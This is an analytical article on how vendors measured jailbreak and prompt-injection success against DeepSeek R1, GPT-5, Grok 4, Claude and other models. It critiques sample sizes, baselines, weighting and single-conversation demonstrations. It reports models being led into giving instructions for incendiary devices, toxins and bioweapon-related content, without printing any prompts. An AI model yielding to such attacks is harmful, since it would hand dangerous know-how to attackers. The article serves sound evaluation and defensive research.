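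ITPro gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26%, the same as o1-preview, but this is a mistake, judging by its other figures. It reports that attacks on Claude succeeded 87.5% of the time for cybercrime and 26.24% on average across the other categories. An overall rate of 36% would be 18 successes in 50 prompts. If seven of those came from eight cybercrime prompts, the other 42 prompts produced 11, or 26.2%. The 26% therefore looks like Claude's rate without cybercrime. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a range of 36% to 96% for the models other than R1 and o1, which fits 36% for Claude.

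If the true success rate of attacks on R1 is p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 is p^50. That chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, when p is about 0.929, which is the lower limit for R1. So a model that would resist 7% of such requests could still have scored 100% in this test. If the population is just HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, the limit rises to 94%, because R1 could have resisted up to 12 of the 200 without any of them appearing in the sample. Neither calculation allows for mistakes by the judge or for harmful requests unlike HarmBench's.

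The models faced the same 50 behaviours, so they can be compared by counting the behaviours on which their results differed. R1 and Llama differed on two, and Llama resisted both. If the two models were equally weak, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model, and both would favour the same model half the time. Chance could easily explain the gap between R1's 100% and Llama's 96%.

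GPT-4o resisted seven behaviours. If it were as vulnerable as R1, a difference that one-sided would be as likely as seven coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens once in 64 tries. That is decent evidence of a difference, but not overwhelming when there are five comparisons. Sabbaghi and colleagues got 86% against GPT-4o with three models guiding the search, but 94% with a single open model. The higher figure is only three behaviours short of R1's score, and three tosses land the same way a quarter of the time. They tried only the three-model version on R1, so 86% is the like-for-like figure, but a modest change to the attack removed more than half the gap.

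The gaps to Gemini, Claude and o1-preview are much too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest, to Gemini, is 18 behaviours, and 18 coin tosses would all land the same way only about once in 131,000 tries. Cisco was right that R1 did far worse than these three, but its phrase "other leading models" is too broad. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security* and a reader's comment under Cisco's post both concluded from the same chart that R1 did not perform considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

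Even if the gap is real, it may come from content filters rather than the models themselves. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that o1-preview and Gemini came with filters that blocked some replies, while they tested Llama without its companion filter, Llama Guard. They mention no filter on R1. The comparison between o1-preview's 26% and R1's 100% is therefore probably between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. In the same experiment, attacks on Cygnet, a Llama variant with a strict filter, succeeded on at most 2% of behaviours. A company that puts R1 behind its own filter would need to test that combination separately.

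### Two figures for o1-preview

The 26% figure for o1-preview became a standard comparison in the press. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, SecurityWeek and ITPro all repeated it. Dyos also described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the 50 were harmful goals, and each was tested with up to 240 prompts.

In the paper, dated 4 February 2025, the figure is 56%. Sabbaghi and colleagues present it as an achievement of their method, since OpenAI had reported 16% for the same model, and they don't mention the 26% in Cisco's post. The increase from 26% to 56% means 15 more successes out of 50. Random variation in o1-preview's replies is unlikely to account for so many, so the team probably changed something in the test, possibly the number of retries. When a filter blocked a reply from o1-preview or Gemini, the researchers repeated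 the query three times before accepting the refusal, because the filters behaved inconsistently. The paper doesn't show whether they had done this for the earlier figure.

The change matters because Cisco's post describes o1 as blocking "a majority of adversarial attacks", but in the paper, o1-preview blocked attacks on only 22 of 50 behaviours. R1 was still clearly weaker, but the gap between them had shrunk from 74 percentage points to 44 within a week. In its roundup of AI threats for February 2025, Cisco (2025) wrote that the paper expanded on the post. The roundup repeated R1's 100% but did not give the new figure for o1-preview.

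### What the follow-up filled in

Cisco's post promised a follow-up report and a follow-up post about jailbreaking reasoning models. The paper appears to be the report. Cisco's page for Paul Kassianik, who wrote the original post, lists nothing by him between January 2025 and February 2026, and his February 2026 piece is about a different subject.

Between them, the post and the paper leave these gaps:

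| Detail | Cisco's post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Where the 50 behaviours came from | HarmBench, 400 behaviours | The 200 standard behaviours |
| Attempts per behaviour | Not given | Up to 240 prompts |
| Rule for judging success | Refusal detection and human checks | Full instructions to the judge, plus manual checks |
| How often the judge was wrong | Not given | Not given |
| Baseline rate with no attack | Not given | Not given |
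| Single-prompt rate for R1 | Not given | Not given |
| Size of R1 model and who hosted it | Not given | Not given |
| Prompts and replies | None | Code for the attack, but only a paragraph about R1 |

The worst omission is the baseline rate, which is the share of the 50 requests that R1 complied with when the tester simply asked. If R1 complied with most of them, it had hardly any safeguards to break and a sophisticated attack algorithm was unnecessary, but if it refused nearly all of them, the algorithm defeated safeguards that did exist. A company deciding whether to use R1 would respond differently to these two cases, and sending 50 plain requests would have cost almost nothing.

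Sabbaghi and colleagues left R1 out of their main table because, they say, they had no time or resources to run the older attack methods on it. That is an ordinary constraint when a model is two weeks old, but it means R1's only score comes from the strongest attack in the study.

### Did cheap training weaken the safeguards?

Cisco suggests in its post that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It names three of them:

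- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers
- chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model works through a problem in steps and checks itself
- distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one

Sabbaghi and colleagues repeat the suggestion in the paper. As ITPro pointed out, there was no direct evidence for it.

To test the idea, the researchers needed a control, a model that differs from R1 only in its training for reasoning. The closest was DeepSeek's own V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model as R1. They could have run the same prompts on both. A score close to 100% for V3 would have meant that the weakness existed without the reasoning training. A much lower score would have supported Cisco's idea, although R1 and V3 may also differ in how much safety training they received.

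The results for the comparison models that Cisco did use are evidence against its explanation. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o scored 96% and 86% without being cheap reasoning models, so a model can do very badly on this test for other reasons. The only other reasoning model in the group, o1-preview, did much better than R1, so training for reasoning does not have to ruin a model's safeguards. Distillation is also an unlikely cause, because Cisco says DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from the large one, and making a smaller copy can't weaken the original.

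Other research gives the idea little support. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked the reasoning training. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53% on the others, a small advantage for reasoning, though results varied somewhat. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), released ten days before Cisco's post, describes experiments in which attack success often fell towards zero as models used more computation for reasoning, though there were important exceptions.

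Cisco later found something similar when it tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in May 2026 with reasoning off and then on. The success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Switching on reasoning in a finished model is not the same as training a model to reason, so neither this result nor OpenAI's settles what happened inside R1. Still, both results would be surprising if reasoning itself damaged safeguards.

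A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek spent little effort on safety. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, came close to saying this when he told *WIRED* that the investment had perhaps not gone into safety and security, as quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. A company short of money or time may both train cheaply and neglect safety, but then the cheap methods are not at fault, and the remedy is to add safety training. DeepSeek's later record fits this reading. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test*, for FAR.AI, reports that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. This suggests that nobody gave priority to fixing a known flaw, although FAR.AI's test doesn't look at causes either.

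### Other firms' figures for R1

Cisco and Qualys, a security software company, were among at least three vendors that published on R1 on 31 January 2025. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) reports that the model failed 58% of 885 jailbreak attacks. The model also failed 61% of 891 checks in which Qualys asked questions in 16 categories and had a judge model assess the answers.

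Qualys tested a distilled version of R1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), not the original, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek made the small version by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's output, so its safeguards may owe as much to Meta's work and the effects of the extra training as to anything in R1. Bachwani names the version clearly in the text, but the title just has "DeepSeek", and a line below it refers to the company's "flagship reasoning model". Information Security Buzz then described the test as one of "the DeepSeek-R1 model".

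Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, gave most of its results as ratios. According to its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), R1 is 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to create harmful output and four times as likely to generate insecure code. R1 is also four times as toxic as GPT-4o and three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus. The first ratio became the headline of the company's press release, *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), also dated 31 January.

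A ratio of 11 could mean 11% against 1%, or 99% against 9%. R1's rate can't exceed 100%, so o1's must have been about 9% or lower. Cisco's team got 26% and then 56% on o1-preview, an earlier version of the same model, so the two firms must have used tests of very different difficulty.

Enkrypt AI's choice of comparison also affects how bad R1 looks. The firm found that 83% of its bias attacks on R1 succeeded, and its headline ratio for bias compares R1 with Claude 3 Opus, which did better. Further down in the report, the firm explains that R1's bias was similar to that of the other two comparison models, GPT-4o and o1. A reader who saw only the summary would miss this and think R1 was unusually biased.

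Other firms gave no rate. KELA, which sells intelligence about cybercrime, published its findings on Monday 27 January, before the other three. Fortune (2025) reported that KELA called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT and said it had jailbroken the model across a wide range of scenarios. Alex Polyakov, who runs the security firm Adversa AI, said that every method worked, including many that had been public for years. A later secondhand account, *AI Model DeepSeek R1 Raises Security Concerns in New Study*, reports that the vendor AppSOC found a 91% failure rate on jailbreak tests, but it omits the details needed to compare that rate with the others.

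| Firm | Version tested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1, size not stated | 50 HarmBench behaviours, up to 240 prompts each | 100% of behaviours |
| Qualys | R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 885 attacks of 18 types | 58% of attacks |
| Qualys | R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 891 questions in 16 categories | 61% of answers |
| Enkrypt AI | R1, size not stated | Own bias test | 83% of attacks |
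| Enkrypt AI | R1, size not stated | Own test of harmful output | 11 times o1's rate |
| KELA | R1, size not stated | Demonstrations | No rate |

Much of the difference between 58% and 100% may come from how the two companies count failures. Qualys reports the percentage of attacks that succeeded, while Cisco reports the percentage of harmful behaviours it elicited after trying many attacks on each. The small model could therefore have failed 58% of Qualys's attacks and still have had a 100% failure rate on Cisco's test.

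The firms also define failure differently. Qualys's 16 categories include factual errors, legal information, profanity and encouraging people to rely too much on AI. A model can fail several of these without helping anyone do harm, so Qualys's 61% failure rate should not be compared with a jailbreak rate. Enkrypt AI's bias test measures something else. The percentages can't be averaged or ranked, but the firms found that R1 and its small relative were easy to misuse, and their use of different methods makes that shared finding somewhat more credible.

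### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

Cisco's later tests were much larger than the one on R1. In the first of these, it attacked eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* lists DeepSeek V3.1 among the eight. SiliconANGLE reports that attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and that their success rate peaked at 92.78% on Mistral Large-2.

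The second was the May 2026 comparison by Conley and Chang. It covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks spread over 1,456 conversations. Single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
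|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Cisco's reporting is better than it was in January 2025. The company gave the sample sizes and reported single prompts separately from longer conversations, so readers can see how a model's score changes when the attacker persists. If Cisco divided the single prompts evenly, each model got 2,006 of them, and chance would move a rate by only about 2 percentage points either way. The sample of conversations is smaller, at about 97 per model.

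SiliconANGLE, however, mentions no public benchmark in its account of the larger test. Cisco ran everything through its own system and scored the replies under its own framework, so the test lacks HarmBench's main advantage, a public list of requests. A rate from Cisco's test can't be compared with R1's 100% to show whether models have improved.

Nova 2 Lite's single-prompt rate is more than four times its multi-turn rate. A model should not be harder to break over several turns than in one, because an attacker who can send several messages can always start with the single prompt that works. The two parts of the test most likely used different requests or different kinds of attack. Cisco concludes that a single-turn score can't stand in for robustness in general, which is fair. But some of GPT-5.4's rise from 2.7% to 24.7%, which SiliconANGLE describes as a roughly ninefold increase, may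 also come from the change of test and not from the attacker's persistence.

In the 2026 report, Cisco asked developers to publish how settings such as reasoning mode, system prompt, temperature and guardrails affect safety, and to release success rates by type of attack with every new model. Of these settings, Cisco's own post on R1 had given only the temperature, and the temperature it gave for o1-preview was wrong.

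## Scores from a vendor's own test suite: GPT-5

SPLX's 8 August 2025 report on GPT-5 combines the results from the firm's private test suite into a score out of 100. GPT-5 scored 11 without a system prompt, and SPLX called it "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". SPLX's table supports a narrower criticism, that GPT-5 did much worse than the older GPT-4o when both had an ordinary system prompt. The table also contradicts what SPLX wrote about its hardening product.

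### What the scores measure

SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on each of three configurations of GPT-5. The first had no system prompt, the second had a "basic" prompt with some safety instructions, and the third had a prompt strengthened by SPLX's hardening tool. SPLX then ran the same suite on GPT-4o for comparison. The scenarios cover four categories:

- security, which includes jailbreaks, access to sensitive data and prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into the text a model reads)
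- safety, which covers harmful content and the potential for misuse
- business alignment, which means refusing tasks outside the model's job, not promoting competitors and not leaking information
- trustworthiness, which covers invented facts, spam and manipulation

| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Trustworthiness | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | Blank | 1.74 |
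| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 100 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 100 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | Not given | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | Not given | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | Not given | 98.82 |

These are pass scores, so higher is safer, the opposite of an ASR. Groups of tests with a higher "risk priority" count for more, according to SplxAI's *Model Benchmarks*, a help page from before the company shortened its name to SPLX. If a chatbot passes 50% of the tests for leaking confidential data and 90% of the tests for swearing, the plain average is 70, but if leaks count three times as much as swearing, the score is 60. SPLX uses priorities designed for public chatbots, and the help page does not give their values.

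### The weights behind the overall score

Hardening raised GPT-5's security score by 12 points and its business alignment score by 24. Trustworthiness stayed at 100, and safety fell by less than 6 points. The overall score fell from 57 to 55, although a plain average of these four scores would have risen from about 61 to about 69.

If the overall score is a weighted average with the same weights in both rows, safety has to count for about 70% or more of the total, and business alignment for 15% at most, to produce both 57 and 55. The overall score of 11 for the model without a system prompt also suggests a heavy weight on safety, because it is close to the safety score of 13.57 while the other two scores are around 2. Perhaps most of the scenarios were safety tests and SPLX pooled all the results. The post gives neither the weights nor the number of scenarios in each category, so readers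 could easily miss how much the overall score seems to depend on safety.

SPLX also writes that the basic prompt "massively improves" trust and the handling of hallucinations, but its table has no trustworthiness score for GPT-5 without a prompt to compare with the 100 it scored with the basic prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 also scored 100 with both kinds of prompt in SPLX's *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025), so the trustworthiness scores can't help a buyer choose between the two models.

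### Did hardening make GPT-5 "enterprise-grade"?

SPLX's summary claims that the hardened prompt makes GPT-5 "enterprise-grade", with the clearest benefits in business alignment and security. With that prompt, GPT-5 scored 67 and 55 in those two categories, and its safety score was lower than with the basic prompt. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* reports the drop in safety.

The 5.6-point drop in safety may be chance. A gap of that size would be unremarkable if a quarter of 1,000 scenarios tested safety and all counted equally. The 24-point gain in business alignment is too large to be chance, so the hardened prompt did help with some things. But SPLX had judged better scores much more harshly three weeks earlier. SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) reports that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, scored 59.52 for security, 82.70 for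 safety and 86.39 for business alignment after hardening. All three scores are higher than GPT-5's, yet SPLX concluded that Kimi K2 was not ready for safe deployment.

SPLX does not publish a pass mark, and its verdicts that summer don't imply a consistent one. The table below adds its results for two more models. *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (SplxAI, 2025) covers xAI's Grok 4, and *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (SPLX, 2025) covers an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

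| Model | Report | Safety, no prompt | Safety, basic prompt | Safety, hardened prompt | Verdict after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14 July | 0.42 | 98.81 | 100 | Fully enterprise-ready |
| Kimi K2 | 17 July | 4.47 | 65.08 | 82.70 | Not ready |
| GPT-5 | 8 August | 13.57 | 57.15 | 51.57 | Enterprise-grade |
| GLM-4.5 | 11 August | 5.37 | 98.94 | 99.86 | Suitable for enterprises |
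| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 26.63 | 99.30 | 99.66 | Nearly ready |

The Kimi K2 summary has a similar problem. It says that Claude without a prompt did better on safety than the hardened Kimi K2, but the report's table lists 39.72 for Claude and 82.70 for Kimi K2. The body of the post correctly compares the two models without prompts. It is worth reading the tables in these reports instead of the summaries.

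High scores after hardening may also overstate how well a system prompt would resist new attacks. In the Grok 4 report, SplxAI explains that its tool looks at the attacks that worked, rewrites the system prompt and tests again "until the model resists the original attacks". The company does not mention keeping a separate set of attacks for the final test, so a score of 100 may be based on the same attacks the prompt was rewritten to resist.

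CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* noted that hardening also added little to Grok 4's security and safety. The basic prompt raised the security score from 0.30 to 90.74, and hardening raised it to 93.60. Hardening improved business alignment more, from 86.18 to 98.20.

GPT-5 did much worse than the other models, but some of the gap between 55 and 97 may come from how well the prompt suited each model. SPLX's earlier *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (SplxAI, 2025) used a hardened prompt written for GPT-4o on GPT-4.1, which then failed two to three times as many tests. Editing the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice didn't fix this. A prompt written from scratch for GPT-4.1 resisted most of the attacks, but it took a lot of research and rewriting. SPLX had been working with GPT-4o for months and had about a day to adapt its prompt to GPT-5.

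### Who wrote the basic prompt?

SPLX's GPT-5 report describes the basic prompt as "a minimal, generic safety instruction layer" in its methods section and as "OpenAI's internal prompt layer" elsewhere. If OpenAI wrote the prompt, the score of 57 reflects the protection OpenAI provides, but if SPLX wrote it, the score depends partly on how good SPLX's instructions were, and a company could score higher or lower with different ones.

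SPLX probably wrote the basic prompt. Three days later, in its GLM-4.5 report, SPLX said it had based the basic prompt on the security instructions that finance software teams usually write. Its Grok 4 report, published before GPT-5's release, also describes the basic prompt as similar to what an average software company would use. But CyberInsider's *GPT-5 Security Evaluation Shows New Model Is Worse Than Outgoing GPT-4o* repeated the claim that the prompt was OpenAI's.

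SPLX did not publish the prompt it used on GPT-5 in August. It presumably could have, since in April it published its finance chatbot's prompts in full, including fake passwords planted to see whether the model would leak them.

### Testing a model that has no instructions

Business alignment makes little sense for a model without a system prompt. The finance chatbot in the GPT-4.1 report had instructions to stick to financial services, so it failed if it answered a trivia question or converted units for a customer. A model with no instructions has no such limits, so it should convert miles to kilometres when asked. It also has no reason to avoid naming a company's competitors when someone asks for a good furniture shop.

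Without a system prompt, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored 0 for business alignment in SPLX's reports, and GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored less than 2. Such uniformly low scores are better evidence that the test doesn't suit models without a system prompt than that all seven models behave badly. SPLX now seems to agree. By October, *How Safe Is Anthropic's "Safest" Model?* (2025) listed business alignment as not tested without a system prompt.

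The security scores have a milder version of the same problem, because the rows of the table come from different sets of tests. Some tests, such as trying to extract the system prompt, are impossible without one, so the basic configuration faces additional and more advanced attacks. SPLX gave this explanation for Claude Opus 4.1, whose score fell from 78.61 to 53.27 when SPLX added the basic prompt. GPT-4o's score fell similarly, from 81.95 to 52.37, which doesn't necessarily mean that safety instructions made the model less secure. GPT-5's increase from 2.26 to 43.27 is probably still a real improvement, since the additional attacks seem to be harder, but the size of the increase means little.

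Businesses normally give a customer-facing chatbot instructions, so GPT-5's score without a system prompt doesn't show that it is "nearly unusable for enterprise." SplxAI's Grok 4 report made this distinction, comparing use without a system prompt to "hobbyist scripts" and wrongly configured developer keys, and use with the basic prompt to a standard production chatbot. On that description, the fair enterprise score for GPT-5 is 57, against GPT-4o's 81. SPLX could have led with that score, which is still poor.

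Testing the model without a system prompt is still useful. With a prompt, the results depend partly on the skill of whoever wrote it, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Removing it tests every model under the same conditions and isolates the effect of training. Developers also send requests to models without any safety instructions, especially in small internal tools. Prompt instructions are a fairly weak defence too, so a company would like to know how well the model resists attacks when an attacker gets round them.

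A model's score without a system prompt doesn't predict how it will behave with one. GPT-5 had a higher safety score than Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 without a system prompt, but a lower score than all three with the basic one. Grok 4's score rose from almost 0 to almost 99. Perhaps xAI trained it to rely on the developer's instructions about what to refuse. A buyer who compared the models only without a system prompt would have rejected Grok 4 first, although it needed only a few safety instructions to score well in SPLX's tests.

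### Was GPT-5 really worse than GPT-4o?

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 37 points higher than GPT-5 on safety and 29 points higher on business alignment. These gaps are too large to be noise, but several things make it hard to conclude that GPT-5 was less safe.

GPT-4o's security score without a system prompt rose from 33.78 in July to 81.95 in August, in what SPLX labels the same category and configuration. Its safety score hardly moved, from 18.04 to 20.06. SPLX doesn't mention the change in the security score, which could come from new tests, new weights or a different version of the model. GPT-5's security score of 2.26 is far below both figures, so it ranks below GPT-4o either way, but the change rules out comparing security scores between reports, even those from the same firm a month apart.

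The way SPLX judged replies may also have lowered GPT-5's scores. OpenAI trained the model to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as is safe instead of refusing outright. SPLX mentions this training but doesn't explain how it decided whether a reply passed. A judge that expects a refusal would fail a cautious partial answer, and GPT-5 would give more of those than GPT-4o. This might explain part of the gap in safety, but probably not all of it, since SPLX also shows GPT-5 complying with a plainly harmful request.

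SPLX also doesn't specify which of the models in the GPT-5 system it tested, or how much reasoning that model used.

Unlike SPLX, F5 Labs scored GPT-5 above GPT-4o. Its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) rates models from 0 to 100 on two scales, one for common jailbreaks and prompt injection (CASI) and one for longer attacks on models that act as agents (ARS). In November 2025, GPT-5 scored 81.88 on ARS and GPT-4o scored 79.48. On CASI, GPT-5 scored 80.31, while GPT-4o was outside the top ten, where the lowest score was 72.60. These results don't refute SPLX's, because the tests are different and three months had passed, but a buyer would have picked a different model depending on which vendor's scores she read.

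SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, had a different explanation for the conflict with OpenAI's own claims. He told CyberScoop (*Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?*, 2025) that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run tests that were "not industry relevant". OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-5 on StrongREJECT. That test is public, so outsiders can check whether its requests are relevant to industry, which they can't do with SPLX's.

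### What a private suite hides and what it offers

SplxAI wrote in April 2025 that its full list of scenarios is its intellectual property, so outsiders can't rerun the test or check whether the requests are harmful. They also can't tell whether a failed business alignment test means the model leaked a password or converted a unit. But customers on the company's platform can see the exact prompts, and the company records how many tests in each group a model passed and failed. It left such counts out of its public posts, though publishing them would have revealed no attacks.

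Scores from different private suites can also be impossible to reconcile. Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* describes another vendor's test of Grok 4, which used 100 prompts per set and human scorers. Grok 4 handled 85% of openly malicious requests safely, but only 10% of jailbreak attempts. SplxAI's safety score for Grok 4 without a prompt was 0.42. If both firms measured correctly, nearly all of SplxAI's safety tests must have used an attack, so its score can't be the share of harmful requests that Grok 4 refuses, though a reader who saw only the score could easily think it was.

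Private suites do have real advantages, the main one being that a developer can't train a model on attacks it hasn't seen. Conley and Chang cite a 2025 survey of 210 AI safety benchmarks that found contaminated data and incentives to game the results. Fresh attacks are also cheap to make. SPLX now belongs to the security company Zscaler, and Zscaler's *The Next Advancement with OpenAI* explains that the red-teaming product has used OpenAI's models since early 2024 to generate attacks. (That does mean the attacks pass through OpenAI's systems before anyone uses them to test an OpenAI model.)

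A private suite can also cover business concerns that public benchmarks leave out. HarmBench has categories for weapons and cybercrime but none for a chatbot that recommends a competitor or reveals its instructions to a customer. When SplxAI introduced its benchmarks, it argued that most existing ones fail to test models under realistic conditions, which is a fair criticism for business chatbots.

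A vendor could keep many of these advantages and still let outsiders check its work. Promptfoo produced its *Grok 4* report with an open-source test kit that covers more than 50 types of vulnerability, and it offers a guide to running the kit. SPLX could keep its newest attacks private and publish its older ones, along with its scoring weights and the number of tests in each category.

### Scored reports on models released in 2026

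Three vendors' reports on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, differ widely in how much they disclose.

| Report | Number of tests | How the vendor combined the results |
|---|---|---|
| SPLX on GPT-5 | More than 1,000 scenarios, no numbers by category | Weights not given |
| SplxAI on Grok 4 | More than 1,000 scenarios, no numbers by category | Weights not given |
| SplxAI on Kimi K2 | Not given | Weights not given |
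| Conley and Chang on 15 models | 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all | Successes divided by attempts |
| PwnClaw Team on two models | 50 attacks from a library of 112 | Score out of 100 |
| F5 Labs, monthly | Not on the leaderboard page | Composite score, with a separate article on methods |

Cisco's report is the clearest of these. Conley and Chang divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts, so a rate of 2.74% for GPT-5.4 means that 55 of 2,006 prompts succeeded. They publish margins of error and warn that the ranking could change if they ran the tests again. Like SPLX in its first configuration, they tested models without the protections of a finished product, but they write that their results do not describe products with system prompts and content filters. SPLX should have put the same caveat beside its claim about enterprises.

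A plain rate also has a weakness, because it counts every prompt equally. Conley and Chang found that failures on single prompts were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that swears too readily could therefore get a worse rate than one that occasionally helps with something dangerous. SPLX's weights are meant to address this problem, which is a good reason both to use weights and to publish them.

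The smallest of the three tests gave a misleading result. *We Tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Against 50 Attacks*, published by the PwnClaw Team on 10 February 2026, five days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, gave both models 95 out of 100. The score must include some weighting or partial credit, because blocking 47 of 50 attacks would give 94% and blocking 48 would give 96%. In the larger tests, Opus 4.6 was also hard to break, but Gemini 3 Pro did far worse. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded more than four times as often on Gemini as on Opus, and in March F5 Labs scored Gemini 64.44 and Opus 96.61 for resistance to common attacks. PwnClaw's 50 attacks were probably too few or too easy to tell the models apart.

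F5 Labs tests many models every month, but the scores vary too much for tracking a model over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 in May 2026 to 74.73 in June, and was back at 91.68 in August. GPT-OSS 120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, fell from 75.78 in April to 64.33 in June. A downloaded model doesn't change by itself, so the most likely cause is a change in the test, and F5 Labs does add new attacks to its suite. F5 Labs nevertheless interprets such movements as changes in the models. For example, it described GPT-5.5's 13-point rise in July as a dramatic improvement.

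Readers can't always check these trends. In April, F5 Labs reported that GPT-5's base and mini models had gained about 30 points since February. But the February table for common attacks on its archive page is identical to the April one, so the earlier scores are missing.

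## Single demonstrations within hours of release

SPLX scored GPT-5 by running more than 1,000 attack scenarios, while NeuralTrust and Tenable each published a report on the model based on one successful conversation. Such a demonstration is quick to produce because it needs no test suite or scoring system. It also falls under the exception that Chouldechova and colleagues make for existence proofs, but that exception covers only the claim that a safeguard failed, and these firms often claimed more.

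Three firms published the five demonstrations in the table. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) describes NeuralTrust's test of Grok-4, and Jordà describes its test of GPT-5. Tenable (2025) posted its GPT-5 result on its blog. AIM Intelligence announced its jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.6 in a press release that also mentioned its earlier jailbreak of Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the published detail about the Gemini jailbreak comes from outlets such as Android Authority, which relied on a Korean newspaper. Jordà gives no time for GPT-5, and the 24-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*.

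| Report | Claimed time | Version tested | Content claimed | Attempts and successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pignati, NeuralTrust, on Grok-4 | 48 hours | Grok-4 through xAI's live interface, no system prompt | Incendiary device, methamphetamine, toxin | 67%, 50% and 30%, number of attempts not given |
| Jordà, NeuralTrust, on GPT-5 | 24 hours | gpt-5-chat | Incendiary device | One success, failures not given |
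| Tenable on GPT-5 | Within 24 hours | "GPT-5", no version given | Incendiary device | One success, failures not given |
| AIM Intelligence on Gemini 3 Pro, through the press | Five minutes | Gemini 3 Pro, settings not given | Smallpox, sarin, explosives | Not given |
| AIM Intelligence on Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 minutes | Opus 4.6, settings not given | Sarin, smallpox, anthrax | Not given |

No outsider appears to have published a repeat of any of these tests. The GPT-5 results come closest to being replicated. NeuralTrust and Tenable got instructions for the same kind of device within days of each other, and SecurityWeek quotes a reply in which the model agreed to tell SPLX how to build a bomb. Because the three firms used different conversations, it is fairly safe to believe that GPT-5's safeguards could fail on this subject in August 2025. AIM Intelligence's two claims have no similar support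 from other firms.

### What one success can show

An attack that works in only 1% of conversations will probably succeed eventually if the tester keeps trying, and readers who see only that success can't tell it from an attack that works every time. Jordà tested a single objective by hand, recorded "Successful instance observed" and called the results qualitative. Tenable needed "just four questions", but that counts only the questions in the successful conversation. Neither firm reports how many conversations failed.

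Jordà's label is modest and accurate, but NeuralTrust also made stronger claims. Jordà writes that some ways of framing the conversation "increased the likelihood" that the model would move towards the goal. This claim about rates would need counts with and without the framing. SecurityWeek quotes the firm as saying it broke the model in "controlled trials", which normally means trials with a comparison.

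One successful attack also doesn't show who is at risk. The furniture shop from earlier would run its chatbot with a system prompt and perhaps a guardrail, and the demonstrations don't show whether the attack would work against that setup. Pignati writes that NeuralTrust's methods work even when a system prompt is present. The Grok-4 test can't support this claim because the model had no system prompt, though the claim may still be true.

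Tenable calls its finding concerning because OpenAI had described GPT-5's safety technology as much more sophisticated than the previous one. But a safeguard can improve a great deal and still fail once, so to show that GPT-5 was no safer than the model before it, Tenable would have had to repeat the same conversations many times with both.

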